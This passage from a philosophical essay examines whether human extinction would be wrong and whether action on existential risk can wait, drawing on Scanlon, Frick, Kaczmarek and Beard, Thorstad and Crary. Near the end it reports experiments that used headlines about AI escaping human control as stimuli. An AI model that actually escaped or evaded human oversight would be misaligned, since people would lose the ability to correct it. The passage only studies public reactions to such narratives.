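2. Civilisation and rational life would come to an end.
3. People already alive would suffer or die.
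4. Living people would go through psychological traumas of various kinds.

She argues that a contractualist can accept only the reasons about pain or death and about psychological trauma.

The loss of civilisation does not in itself count as an objection, because Scanlon requires every objection to a principle to come from some individual's point of view. Nobody can reject a principle on impersonal grounds alone, such as the thought that the universe might be poorer without reason or music.

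Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, quote and dispute Finneron-Burns's case for leaving out people who are never born. She argues that if we follow a principle that lets us not create a certain person, that person never exists and so never bears any burden. In her view, existence is something a person needs in order to have interests, not an interest itself. She adds that if possible people could object to not being created, even everyday activities would be wrong, because they prevent certain people from existing.

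A contractualist can still object strongly to a nuclear war or an engineered plague, since each victim could complain about her own death. But extinction adds little to those complaints. If a war kills everyone rather than 99 per cent of humanity, the last 1 per cent have the same complaint as the other victims, and nobody has a further one about the centuries that will never happen. Parfit thought that the loss of the last 1 per cent made a greater difference than the loss of the first 99, and a contractualist who accepts only these two reasons can't agree with him.

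### Infertility by force and by choice

The infertility virus would kill nobody, but it would cause great misery. Many people long for children, and others would lose heart in their work, as Scheffler expects. Later, people in their eighties would have no younger nurses or farmers. All of them could reasonably reject a principle that lets scientists release such viruses.

Now suppose that the virus also makes people perfectly content to be childless, and that machines look after them in old age. Nobody suffers or grieves. The main wrong now seems to be that the scientist tampered with billions of people without asking them. The two reasons, which concern pain, death and trauma, don't quite cover this, but a contractualist could easily add it as another complaint that living people have.

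Even that complaint no longer applies if every adult freely decides not to have children, because nobody has done anything to anyone without their consent. A principle that forced people to become parents would put a very heavy burden on them, above all on women, and they could reasonably reject it. On this view, a gentle extinction that everybody chose would not be wrong.

Complete agreement would be hard to get, though. A girl who is five when the adults decide can't consent, and she may be one of the last people alive when she is ninety. If she would be lonely and hungry by then, she has a serious complaint. Having a few more children to keep her company would only pass the problem on to them. A contractualist can therefore accept voluntary extinction only if the youngest people can expect a tolerable old age.

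### People who never exist

Beard and Kaczmarek think that contractualists can also take the interests of the unborn into account. They rely on a late paper in which Parfit argued that coming into existence can be good for a person without being better for her than never existing. Suppose a couple could have a daughter, Mia, who would live happily for eighty years. If they have her, the outcome is good for her. If they don't, she isn't worse off, because she never exists, but they have passed up an outcome that would have been good for her. Parfit proposed that one outcome is in one way worse than another if it benefits people less. This person-affecting principle is wider than the usual one, and it implies that the infertility virus would be very bad.

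Beard and Kaczmarek argue that Finneron-Burns is wrong to equate a person's interests with avoiding burdens, because people also have an interest in receiving benefits. They point out that most people think it wrong to create a child whose life would be nothing but agony, even though that child would not otherwise have existed. It is odd to accept that existence can be bad for someone but deny that it can be good.

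Finneron-Burns could agree that existence would be good for Mia and still deny that Mia has a complaint. A couple who create the child in agony have to answer to her, but a couple who don't create Mia have nobody to answer to. This also explains why many people think there is a strong reason not to create miserable people but no similar reason to create happy ones. Failing to throw a rope to a drowning man is different from not creating Mia, because he exists whether or not he gets the rope.

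Beard and Kaczmarek would say this answer assumes what it has to prove, namely that only people who exist in the outcome we choose can object to our choice. But they accept that nothing they say could force a contractualist to change her mind.

They also have to stop the claims of the unborn from overriding everyone else's, and they suggest doing this by giving priority to people who will exist whatever we do. But eighty happy years are an enormous benefit. If the priority is modest, Mia's claim will outweigh her parents' mild preference for a quiet house, and they will have a duty to conceive her. If the priority is absolute, Mia's claim matters only when no living person has anything to lose.

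Whether a contractualist has a duty to possible people depends on whether they admit claims from such people. The constructivist idea that agreement makes principles correct doesn't settle who has to agree. On a Humean view, whether there is such a duty depends on what each person values, and few childless people believe they have wronged the children they never conceived.

### Humanity as something to cherish

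Other philosophers look for a reason to prevent extinction that doesn't depend on the unborn. Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, suggests that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake and not just because it is useful to someone. Natural wonders, great works of art and cultures also have this kind of value, and people who appreciate them properly want them to survive. Frick finds humanity special for its language, rational thought, sensitivity to moral reasons, art, science and sense of history, among other things.

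The proposal suits people who think that adding a happy person to the world makes it neither better nor worse. The philosopher John Broome, whom Frick follows here, observed that when we judge whether to make a road safer, we count the people the change would save and ignore their descendants. Beard and Kaczmarek reply that we may ignore the descendants only because we have no idea how their lives will go. When we can predict this, as with research to spare future people a disability, we count the effect on them. That is a fair point about how well future people live, but it doesn't show that we value there being more of them.

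In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns asks what is supposed to survive. We can cherish the Great Sphinx without wanting more Sphinxes, and Frick wants to say something similar about humanity. But the Sphinx can last a very long time on its own, while humanity lasts only if new people replace those who die, as a forest lasts only if new trees keep growing. Cherishing humanity therefore means wanting more people to exist, though not as many as possible.

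She also describes three futures in which our species survives but something seems to have ended:

- A catastrophe leaves only a man and a woman, who can feed themselves but can't rebuild the population.
- A virus takes away everyone's ability to reason, so that nobody can make art or do science.
- Everybody lives a wretched life, perhaps under a totalitarian world government.

These cases suggest that people value what human beings can do and how they live, rather than the mere survival of *Homo sapiens*. Frick agrees that the point is not for humanity merely to endure in grim conditions. But if the value lies entirely in our abilities and achievements, and other creatures could carry these on, then humanity in this sense could continue without any humans.

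A constructivist can accept that something has final value, because this means only that it is valued for its own sake, whatever the source of the value. Callicott says the pupfish has value for its own sake because people value it that way, and he could say the same of humanity. On a Humean view, that value then gives a reason only to those people. Korsgaard's duty to value the capacity for choice doesn't by itself require that someone always have that capacity. She would also ask for whom the loss of humanity would be bad.

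Final value seems to give only a reason to protect something, not a duty owed to anyone. People who let the Sphinx crumble don't wrong the Sphinx, though they may wrong someone who loves it.

### What the dead gave up

Finneron-Burns writes that "we can only wrong someone who did, does or will actually exist". The word "did" includes the dead, and Kaczmarek and Beard argue in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* that even a unanimous decision to die out would wrong past people who gave up their lives, health or livelihoods for posterity, because it would make those sacrifices less worthwhile.

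In Kaczmarek and Beard's main example, Jeff is dying through no fault of his own, and a stranger called Michael gives him part of his liver, which shortens Michael's life by ten years. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies within four months. Most people feel that Jeff has wronged Michael, even if Michael never finds out. Kaczmarek and Beard conclude that someone who accepts a great sacrifice of this kind has a duty to make good use of it.

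Finneron-Burns (2021), in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness*, objects that it is unclear what it means to realise the benefits of a sacrifice, and that the argument assumes without support that existence can benefit people. Kaczmarek and Beard, in *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, describe her objections in more detail and answer them. One objection is that nobody can betray a trust they never agreed to. For example, if a man gives his neighbours a million dollars in the hope that they will pay for their children's education, and they buy a new kitchen instead, they haven't betrayed him.

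Kaczmarek and Beard think that the neighbours have betrayed me a little, but may have a good enough excuse, because giving up the kitchen would be a sacrifice of their own, and perhaps I can't ask that of them. The duty never requires people to give up more for the dead than the dead gave up for them. Its strength depends on how much more worthwhile the original sacrifice would become, how much the people who benefited from it would have to give up, and how well this fits with burdens they would be willing to bear anyway.

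As for existence, they assume only that a good life is good for the person who has it. They don't claim that this gives possible people any right to be created. Future lives matter to the argument because they make past sacrifices more worthwhile, so it is the dead who have a complaint against extinction. They also ask why so many of us are grateful to Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who helped to avert a nuclear exchange during a false alarm. Many people born since would never have existed without him, and if existence can't be good for anyone, it is hard to see what those people are grateful for.

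Among proposals that don't rely on claims of the unborn, this one comes closest to giving us a duty to someone. Contractualists can accept it if they let the dead object to principles. Epicureans must reject it, because nothing we do now affects what the dead feel. On a Humean view, people have this duty only if they already care about deserving what others gave them, as many do.

It is less clear how long a future the dead can demand. A soldier who died in 1944 may have hoped that his children would grow up in freedom, and they did. He probably wasn't thinking of the year one million, and his sacrifice was already very worthwhile by 1990. Kaczmarek and Beard answer that it can always become more worthwhile. But each extra century presumably adds less to a sacrifice that has already achieved its purpose, while having children remains as great a burden as ever for people who don't want them.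 The limits Kaczmarek and Beard themselves place on what the dead can demand might well permit the voluntary extinction they set out to condemn.

### Science without an ending

Jonathan Knutzen's *Unfinished Business* finds a reason for humanity to continue in the work itself rather than in the people who began it. Science aims at a systematic understanding of nature, and we have made some progress towards it. Knutzen thinks it would be good to get further, even if the knowledge made nobody's life better. Finding out whether there is intelligent life elsewhere might be a reason for humanity to continue. Making sure that nobody goes hungry is more urgent, but it is only a reason to feed the people who exist, not a reason for there to be more people.

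Painting and music cannot be completed, and Knutzen distinguishes the value of continuing them from the value of making progress. His account is about progress, so the reason it gives against extinction would disappear if scientists ever completed their task, and would never have existed if nobody had begun it. Knutzen accepts this because he thinks there are other reasons against extinction.

Masny (2025), in *Meaningful Lives and Meaningful Futures*, argues that Knutzen draws the wrong conclusions from his own comparison between a meaningful future for humanity and a meaningful individual life. On Susan Wolf's account, a meaningful life comes from active involvement in worthwhile projects that a person cares about. These include making art and helping others as well as adding to knowledge, and people can continue them indefinitely. Someone who has drifted through life without projects also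 has a reason to start one. If humanity is similar, it had a reason to continue even before anyone thought of science.

Masny's third criticism is of Knutzen's claim that his account, unlike one that adds up welfare, gives special importance to history. Suppose billions of people working together finish science in fifty years, or the same number, spread over many generations, finish it in five thousand. Masny sees no reason to think the slower version is more meaningful. On his view, we need a long future only because science happens to take a long time, just as we would need one to fit in trillions of happy lives.

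If Masny is right, Knutzen's proposal becomes rather like Bostrom's, with meaning in place of happiness. One difference may remain, because Wolf thinks that a life needs enough meaning, not as much as possible, and the same could be true of humanity's history. Knutzen could also give up the comparison with individual lives, but he would then need some other account of what makes a future meaningful.

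Neither of them claims that we have a duty to finish science. A generation that abandoned it would wrong nobody, unless their sacrifices give dead scientists a complaint of the kind Kaczmarek and Beard describe. A Humean can accept that people who care how the story of physics turns out have this reason. But Wolf requires the projects to be objectively worthwhile, and a Humean would have to take that to mean worthwhile in light of everything people value.

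### The last generation

In *A good exit*, Handfield doubts that progress is worth much for its own sake. Discovering the chemical elements slowly is no better than discovering them quickly. If our best achievements are behind us, a long decline might even spoil the record, as some people think Muhammad Ali's last two fights spoiled his. Handfield argues that the main reasons to prolong the species are partial, meaning they come from people's own attachments and projects.

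His starting point is close to Lenman's. Members of the last generation would see their projects end prematurely, and one more generation would spare them that. The new people would then be the last generation and suffer the same loss, but postponing extinction wouldn't make them worse off, since otherwise they would not exist. Person-affecting reasons therefore favour postponing extinction every time the question comes up.

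Handfield uses a simple model to show where this can lead. The wellbeing *w* of generation *i* has two parts:

wᵢ(n) = pᵢ + sᵢ(n)

*p* stands for private goods, which a generation produces for itself, and *s* for shared goods, which it gets from later people who continue its projects. Shared goods depend on *n*, the total number of generations.

Suppose, with made-up figures, that the present generation has private goods worth 50, and that having successors would add another 20, raising its wellbeing to 70. The successors would live on a ruined planet, with private goods of −30 and nobody to come after them, so their lives would be worth −30 overall. The present generation has a partial reason to have children, although from an impartial point of view it would be better if those children never existed. If creating such people also harms them, Handfield thinks it may be wrong to prolong the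 species.

He is confident that our descendants will face this choice eventually, because the sun will make the earth uninhabitable and the universe will later run out of usable energy. They will also be tempted not to notice that the time has come. But he doesn't think we are in that position. Even after a severe climate disaster or a nuclear war, later generations would have a fair chance of flourishing.

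Humean constructivists should find Handfield's view the easiest to accept, since it begins with what people are attached to. On this view, most people now alive have a reason to prevent humanity from going extinct soon, but no duty to anyone to do so, and people who are happy to be the last generation don't have even that reason. The view also gives no one a reason to want humanity to exist in the year one million, except the people who will be alive shortly before then.

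### How much humanity's survival can outweigh

Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, raises a problem for anyone who counts a further value besides the welfare of future people. He discusses Frick, Kaczmarek and Beard, and part of Scheffler's view, and the problem seems to affect Knutzen too. None of these philosophers thinks humanity should survive no matter how bad future lives would be. If everyone in the future would be miserable, it would be better for people to stop having children. So at some point bad lives must outweigh the additional value, and Fanciullo asks where that point is.

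He imagines a series of possible futures. At one end, every life is barely worth living, and at the other, every life is barely not worth living. Each future differs from the next in only one life. For example, suppose there will be 1,000 people, that a life counts as 1 if it is barely worth living and −1 if it is barely not, and that humanity's survival is worth an extra 100. Extinction counts as 0.

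| Lives worth living | Lives not worth living | Total welfare | Total with the extra 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| 500 | 500 | 0 | 100 |
| 499 | 501 | −2 | 98 |
| 450 | 550 | −100 | 0 |
| 449 | 551 | −102 | −2 |
| 0 | 1,000 | −1,000 | −900 |

If only welfare counts, survival becomes worse than extinction with the 501st bad life. If the extra value of 100 also counts, survival becomes worse with the 551st. But nobody can say why the extra value should be 100 rather than 40 or 300, and Fanciullo thinks any particular answer would be arbitrary.

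Defenders of the additional value could say that survival has it only when total welfare isn't negative. The 501st bad life would then remove the value completely. But the value would change the verdict only when good and bad lives balance exactly, and Fanciullo doubts that a value with so little effect is worth believing in.

They could also say that some futures are neither better nor worse than extinction, nor exactly as good. Parfit thought that Einstein and Bach compared in this way, since neither was the greater genius and one more paper by Einstein would not have put him ahead. But a future in which every life is bad is plainly worse than extinction, so there must still be a point at which the futures become worse, and nobody can say where that is either.

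Fanciullo admits that none of this proves the additional values don't exist. Most people couldn't name the exact price at which they would sell their grandmother's ring, yet the ring still means something to them. A Humean constructivist can add that the weight of humanity's survival depends on how much people care about survival compared with suffering, and is not a hidden fact we have failed to discover. How much people care is vague and varies from person to person, but it isn't arbitrary.

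An additional value can also matter when it doesn't change whether survival is better than extinction. In the top row of the table, it makes survival worth 1,100 instead of 1,000. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, notes that exactly how good survival is may determine how much weight to give preventing extinction compared with other priorities. Kaczmarek and Beard can also reply that a duty to the dead isn't simply another quantity to add to the total.

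Fanciullo prefers the view that the value of humanity's future is just the total welfare of the people in it. This view gives a clear answer for every row of the table, but it has well-known problems. It implies that any population of people with excellent lives is worse than some much larger population of people whose lives are barely worth living. In an abstract that Queen's University reproduces, the philosopher Owen Clifton points out that a dystopia may contain more total happiness than a utopia. If only the total matters, losing the dystopia would then be worse, which is very hard to believe.

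Constructivists have particular trouble with the total. Scanlon's theory excludes the total because it is impersonal, and Korsgaard doubts that such sums describe anything good. A Humean can accept that people who value the total, as some longtermists do, have a very strong reason to prevent extinction. That reason becomes a duty only if we add that people must do whatever produces the most good. Even then, the duty would not be owed to the people who make up the total, because they would never exist if we failed in it.

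## Whether action can wait

Many people accept that they have some reason to prevent an existential catastrophe but think that action can wait. They may mean different things by this. Suppose a town council hears that an old dam might fail and does nothing this year. The councillors may be waiting for engineers to find a cheaper repair. They may care less about the people who will live below the dam in fifty years than about those who live there now. Or they may care about both groups equally but want to rebuild the hospital first. Someone could defend any one of these reasons for waiting and reject the other two.

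### Waiting for knowledge or money

Work on deflecting asteroids can sensibly wait. David Thorstad's article *High risk, low reward* cites Toby Ord's estimate that all natural hazards together have about a one in ten thousand chance of causing an existential catastrophe in the next century. Ord and others also think developing ways to deflect asteroids now would be a mistake, because miners or armies who used the technology would be more likely to send an asteroid towards the earth than away from it. Astronomers can keep watching the sky, and if they find an asteroid on its way, engineers can start work then.

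People in thirty years will probably know more about which dangers are real, and will probably be richer. Beard and Kaczmarek add that even today's billionaires may be poor compared with many people in later centuries, so it may be unfair to ask anyone now to pay for something that later people could afford much more easily.

The main reason not to wait is that nobody can undo an existential catastrophe. A council that chooses wrongly about the hospital can correct its mistake, but humanity has to die out only once for everything after that to be lost. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent per century, spread evenly. The chance of getting through thirty years is then:

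0.8^(30/100) ≈ 0.935

So a thirty-year wait carries a risk of about 6.5 per cent. If the catastrophe were extinction, that would mean about 520 million expected deaths among eight billion people.

This is a serious drawback, but waiting could still be worth it. A hypothetical programme that started today and cut each year's risk by about a tenth would bring the century's risk down from 20 per cent to 18. If people wait thirty years, they run the full 6.5 per cent risk in that time and then face about 14.5 per cent over the remaining seventy. To do as well overall, the delayed programme would have to cut that remaining risk by about 15 per cent. Waiting is therefore better if thirty years of learning and saving make the programme more than one and a half times as effective. That isn't an absurd hope, since a fund that grows by 3 per cent a year more than doubles in that time.

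The result depends heavily on the risk being spread evenly across the century. If Evan Hubinger is right that the chance of extinction within a decade is more than 10 per cent, much of the century's risk comes early, and a programme that starts in thirty years will start too late to reduce it.

People also don't learn more just by waiting. In Bostrom's calculations about when to launch a superintelligence, waiting makes the launch safer because researchers use the time to study the system. Delaying a dangerous launch to allow that research is a way of acting on existential risk. If people delay the research too, they are not acting on the risk, and in thirty years they may know little more than they do now.

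### An excuse that every generation can give

Suppose people wait thirty years because their successors will be wiser and richer. Those successors can then wait for the same reason. At a risk of 20 per cent per century, ten successive delays carry a 49 per cent chance of catastrophe, although no generation takes a risk of more than 6.5 per cent.

Stephen Gardiner calls this kind of behaviour intergenerational buck-passing in *A Perfect Moral Storm* (2011). In his simplest case, the generations never overlap, each cares only about its own lifetime, and each can benefit itself in ways that harm later generations, such as by burning cheap fuel. Almost every generation would prefer that all of them stopped. But when its turn comes, each does better by carrying on, because its predecessors have already acted and its successors can't retaliate. Gardiner also warns that people in this position are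 easily persuaded by bad arguments for delay, because delay suits them.

Real generations overlap, and most people care about their grandchildren. A catastrophe in the next few decades would also kill the people who had delayed action. So the temptation to delay is strongest with dangers that will come later, such as drums of waste that will leak in 300 years.

Gardiner's argument also raises a problem for the point about fairness. Beard and Kaczmarek imagine a collapsed mine in which 200 miners could free 100 who are trapped, with each rescuer saving one. In another shaft, only two miners can reach the one who is trapped. They think a miner in the crowded shaft has a weaker duty to help, because many of the others could also refuse without anyone dying. They think we are in a similar position towards people in the distant future, whom many later generations could help. They leave open what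 follows if we know that those generations won't help. Gardiner gives a reason to expect that later generations won't help if each of them reasons as we do.

Waiting may still be reasonable in some cases. Astronomers, for example, would stop waiting if they found an asteroid on course for the earth. Someone who wants to set existential risk aside "for now" should be able to name a similar condition and explain why people will still have time to act once it is met.

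### What a safer century adds

How much the far future loses through a delay depends on how dangerous later centuries will be. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, extends a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski to work this out. He assumes that every century of human life has the same value, v, that the risk of extinction in every century is r, and that a century counts only if humanity gets through it. The expected value of the future is then:

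v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

If r is 20 per cent, the future is worth only 4v, however long the earth stays habitable.

Now suppose that people could remove all of this century's risk but none of the risk in later centuries. They would be certain to survive this century, which is worth v, and would then face the same prospects as before, worth 4v. The total would rise from 4v to 5v, a gain of v. The gain would be the same if the risk in every century were 2 per cent or 90 per cent. A higher risk gives them more to remove, but it also lowers the expected value of the future they would save.

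A century of human life is an enormous benefit, and Thorstad doesn't deny that some efforts may be worth their cost for the sake of people now alive. But his result drastically lowers Bostrom's estimate. Bostrom gave a risk reduction of one part in a hundred million an expected value of a hundred million lives. If each century contains a billion lives and the risk stays at 20 per cent per century, the same reduction is worth about fifty lives.

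The longtermist's best reply is that the danger will fall. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent this century and 0.1 per cent in every later one. If humanity gets through this century, it can expect a future worth 1,000v, counting this century itself. Removing a 20 per cent chance of losing that adds:

0.2 × 1,000v = 200v

The fall in risk also means that people lose far more value by waiting. Removing this century's risk gains them 200v, while removing the next century's instead gains only 0.8v, because there is a 20 per cent chance that they won't be there to do it and little risk left to remove if they are. If the risk never falls, waiting a century still gains 0.8v, but acting now gains only v. The case for acting now on behalf of the far future therefore depends on this being an unusually dangerous time.

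The dangerous period also has to be short. The table shows the value of removing this century's risk in different cases, calculated using Thorstad's formula with a risk of 20 per cent in each dangerous century.

| Dangerous centuries, including this one | Later risk 1% per century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20v | 200v | 2,000v |
| 2 | 16v | 160v | 1,600v |
| 5 | 9v | 83v | 820v |
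| 10 | 4v | 28v | 269v |
| 20 | 1.3v | 3.9v | 30v |
| 50 | 1v | 1v | 1v |

*High risk, low reward* compares two people who have a 20 per cent chance of dying each day. One faces this danger only for a weekend and will then probably live a long and happy life, so it makes sense for her to devote a great deal to surviving until Monday. The other faces it every day for a year. He will almost certainly die whatever he does about today's danger, and would do better to enjoy the time he has.

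### Whether the danger will fall

Thorstad considers several reasons to expect existential risk to fall and finds none of them strong enough. One is Ord's hope that humanity will grow wiser, for instance by becoming more united. But some countries already contain at least 5 per cent of the world's people, so a government that acted for everyone would have at most twenty times as many people to protect as their governments do. That might make it take existential risk more seriously, but the risk needs to fall by much more than twentyfold.

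Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that societies spend more on safety as they get richer, because they have more to lose and less use for extra goods. Thorstad replies that new technology causes most of the danger, and that safety technology, such as asteroid deflection, can itself be dangerous. Societies also don't always spend their money sensibly. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but a deliberate pandemic could spread between nearby planets, and it will be a very long time before people are far enough apart for distance to protect them.

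*Extinction risk and longtermism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Thorstad treats all risks as recurring. Nuclear war is a recurring risk, but humanity may face the danger from superintelligence only once, or never if superintelligence turns out to be impossible. A benign superintelligence might also protect people from other dangers, a possibility Thorstad leaves aside.

The essay also objects to assuming a fixed rate of extinction. Even a constant risk of 0.1 per cent a year would give humanity less than one chance in 22,000 of lasting ten thousand years, and nobody knows the future well enough to be so pessimistic. The essay suggests a probability of 5 or 10 per cent that something will make humanity safe for a very long time. When a reader asked why 5 per cent and not 0.5 or 50, the author replied that the figure was a subjective judgement.

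Even a guess like this makes a considerable difference. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the risk drops to 0.1 per cent after this century, and otherwise it stays at 20 per cent, removing this century's risk adds about 21v, which is far more than v but still much less than Bostrom needs. The figure becomes astronomical only if we give some weight to futures in which people are almost perfectly safe or live in vast numbers, and Tarsney's doubts about tiny probabilities of enormous gains then become relevant.

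The model also treats every existential catastrophe as extinction. Thorstad doubts that including other kinds would make it more important to reduce the risk. That is hard to accept for a permanent tyranny. If its subjects' lives were worse than not existing, preventing it would spare people those lives as well as save the good centuries it would replace.

### Caring less about later people

Economists often give future benefits less weight, but not always because they care less about future people. They set the discount rate with a formula that goes back to Ramsey:

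discount rate = δ + ηg

Here g is the rate at which people are getting richer, and η is how quickly an extra pound loses its value as they do. This part of the formula reflects only the fact that a pound helps a rich person less than a poor one. The term δ is the pure time preference, which Ramsey called indefensible in 1928. The economist William Nordhaus has used 1.5 per cent a year for δ. At that rate, a benefit to someone living in 500 years counts for about 1/1,710 as much as the same benefit today.

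Riedener, in *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, gives a reason to doubt that time matters in itself. Suppose the universe will freeze at midnight for a thousand years without anyone noticing. If your partner's birthday is tomorrow, you have just as much reason to buy a present as you would without the freeze.

Even if it doesn't matter when people live, our relationship to them might. In *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?*, Mogensen points out that he cares more about his wife than about other people without thinking those others have a lower moral status. Most of us think parents may favour their children and, to a lesser degree, their grandchildren. He proposes that the people now alive, taken together, may likewise favour the next generation over later ones, because the next generation are our children and later people will be ever more distantly related to us.

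Mogensen illustrates how a whole generation could have favourites with the example of two mothers, Hiroko and Nadezhda, who can save any two of three drowning people if they work together. The three are Hiroko's son, Nadezhda's daughter and a stranger to both mothers. Neither mother has a special reason to save the other's child, but together they have most reason to save the son and daughter.

Kinship can only add to the concern we owe to everybody, so distant descendants should never count for less than strangers alive today. Mogensen thinks weighting ourselves 1,710 times as heavily as strangers would be excessive clan loyalty, and suggests that the weight of later people should never fall below 1/500. At that weight, the hundred million lives in Bostrom's result count as 200,000. Mogensen admits that his view may still require very great sacrifices from people alive now.

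Beard and Kaczmarek start from the fact that people can help those who come after them but not those who came before. They imagine two collapsed mineshafts joined by a tunnel that people can only travel from shaft A to shaft B. Anyone who isn't trapped can help the miners in B, but only people already in A can help the miners there. If all the rescuers cared equally about everyone, the miners in B would get more care than those in A. They argue that rescuers in A should therefore give priority to the miners trapped there, and that for similar reasons people now should care somewhat more about each other than about later generations.

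This reasoning gives much less support to neglecting existential risk. If people let humanity die out this century, nobody will be left to correct the mistake. Beard and Kaczmarek conclude that a time preference makes it less important to maximise total future happiness, but only slightly less important that humanity has a future at all.

Whether that is right depends on how the preference works. Beard and Kaczmarek suggest that people today should bear a cost for the future only if the benefit exceeds what the money would have earned by then at the long-term rate of interest. At 3 per cent, a benefit in 500 years would have to be more than two million times the cost. Very few actions could pass this test on their distant benefits alone, though preventing extinction also benefits people in the next few generations.

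### Music for creatures that sense magnets

Riedener's argument is about what it would do to our own lives if we cared as much about people in a million years as about people today. He imagines Leah, who loves modern dance but teaches Zen, even though she finds meditation tedious and doesn't really believe the philosophy. There is something inauthentic about her life, because she organises it around a value she doesn't appreciate.

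People in a million years may be so different from us that devoting ourselves to their good would put us in Leah's position. They might sense magnetic fields, for example, and enjoy performances in which others move magnets around them. Riedener thinks we can't appreciate such things and mostly can't even guess what they will be. We can only want those people's lives to be good in some way or other, without knowing the things we would be praising.

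He adds that we would get less meaning from helping them. Egan donates sperm, and Djamila brings up the resulting child, Imani, with great love and care. If Imani has a wonderful life, that adds more meaning to Djamila's life than to Egan's, because so much of what is good about Imani's life reflects who Djamila is. Someone whose work today leads, through countless accidents, to a happy life in a million years is more like Egan.

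This is a persuasive objection to a life in which the distant future decides everything, including one's job and friendships. It is less convincing about the harms that existential risk threatens. We may not understand the music, but we know what it is to live in fear of the police, and we can want to spare people that without knowing anything else about them. Riedener also assumes that several things besides pleasure make a life good. If pleasure were the only good, he says, we could care about it authentically wherever it occurred.

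Riedener allows that we might genuinely care about the flourishing of our species. He doesn't think anyone may ignore the far future, and he says we should probably do much more for it than we do now. His "contemporaries" also include people living in the next couple of hundred years. So even if he is right about the year one million, he gives no reason to neglect a catastrophe that might happen this century.

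Mogensen, Beard and Kaczmarek also leave later people with some weight. A compounding discount shrinks that weight towards zero, but slowly. At 1.5 per cent a year, someone living a century from now still counts for more than a fifth as much as someone today. Later people have no weight only if nobody matters except those who already exist. That would mean the directors who bury the leaking drums do nothing wrong, which hardly anyone believes.

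### Attention and money

In *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023), the philosopher Alice Crary argued that longtermism "diverts attention from current misery" and leaves the social and economic causes of that misery unexamined. One of her main examples is climate change, which longtermists tend to treat as less urgent than AI or engineered diseases because some people would probably survive it. Crary finds this callous because climate change is already killing and displacing people, and it does most harm to Indigenous and other racialised groups who have long suffered injustice.

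Other critics have said similar things about AI. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 article, responds to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop discussing "tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this charge in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI escaping human control and threatening humanity. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely these outcomes were and how much they would matter.

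The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently make people less worried about present harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. In the second experiment, people who had read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the result fell just short of significance after correcting for the number of tests. The drop didn't appear when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the test with 4,800 people. Participants generally thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

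In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report that warnings about extinction haven't produced lasting public action. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found more concern about jobs, relationships and mental health. Most of the researchers work for campaigning organisations that want the public to take part in governing AI, so they have a practical interest in which messages work. If they are right, talk of extinction seems unlikely to crowd out everything else, at least among the general public.

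Reading a few headlines is very different from following the news for years, though, and people give up nothing when they answer a survey. Crary is largely concerned with money and influence. A foundation that gives a million dollars to research on AI safety can't give the same million to a malaria charity, however worried its directors remain about malaria. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments can't show whether donors or governments have made that choice, or whether it was a bad one.

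Bramble (2023), in *The Heart of the Problem with Longtermism*, thinks there is less conflict in practice than this suggests. Most longtermists currently favour policies that would also help people now alive, such as preventing pandemics and nuclear war, partly because they can't predict very distant effects. But if they could, their view would require huge sacrifices that anyone who puts present needs first will find unacceptable, including leaving people today with poor healthcare and too little food.

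People can put present needs first and still do something about existential risk. For example, a council can rebuild its hospital while also paying someone to inspect a dam.

Crary doesn't want people to stop thinking about the future. She argues that environmental and anti-racist movements were fighting for a just and liveable future long before longtermism existed, and that protecting the climate will require new values and major social change. Setting the future aside for now would mean abandoning that work too.
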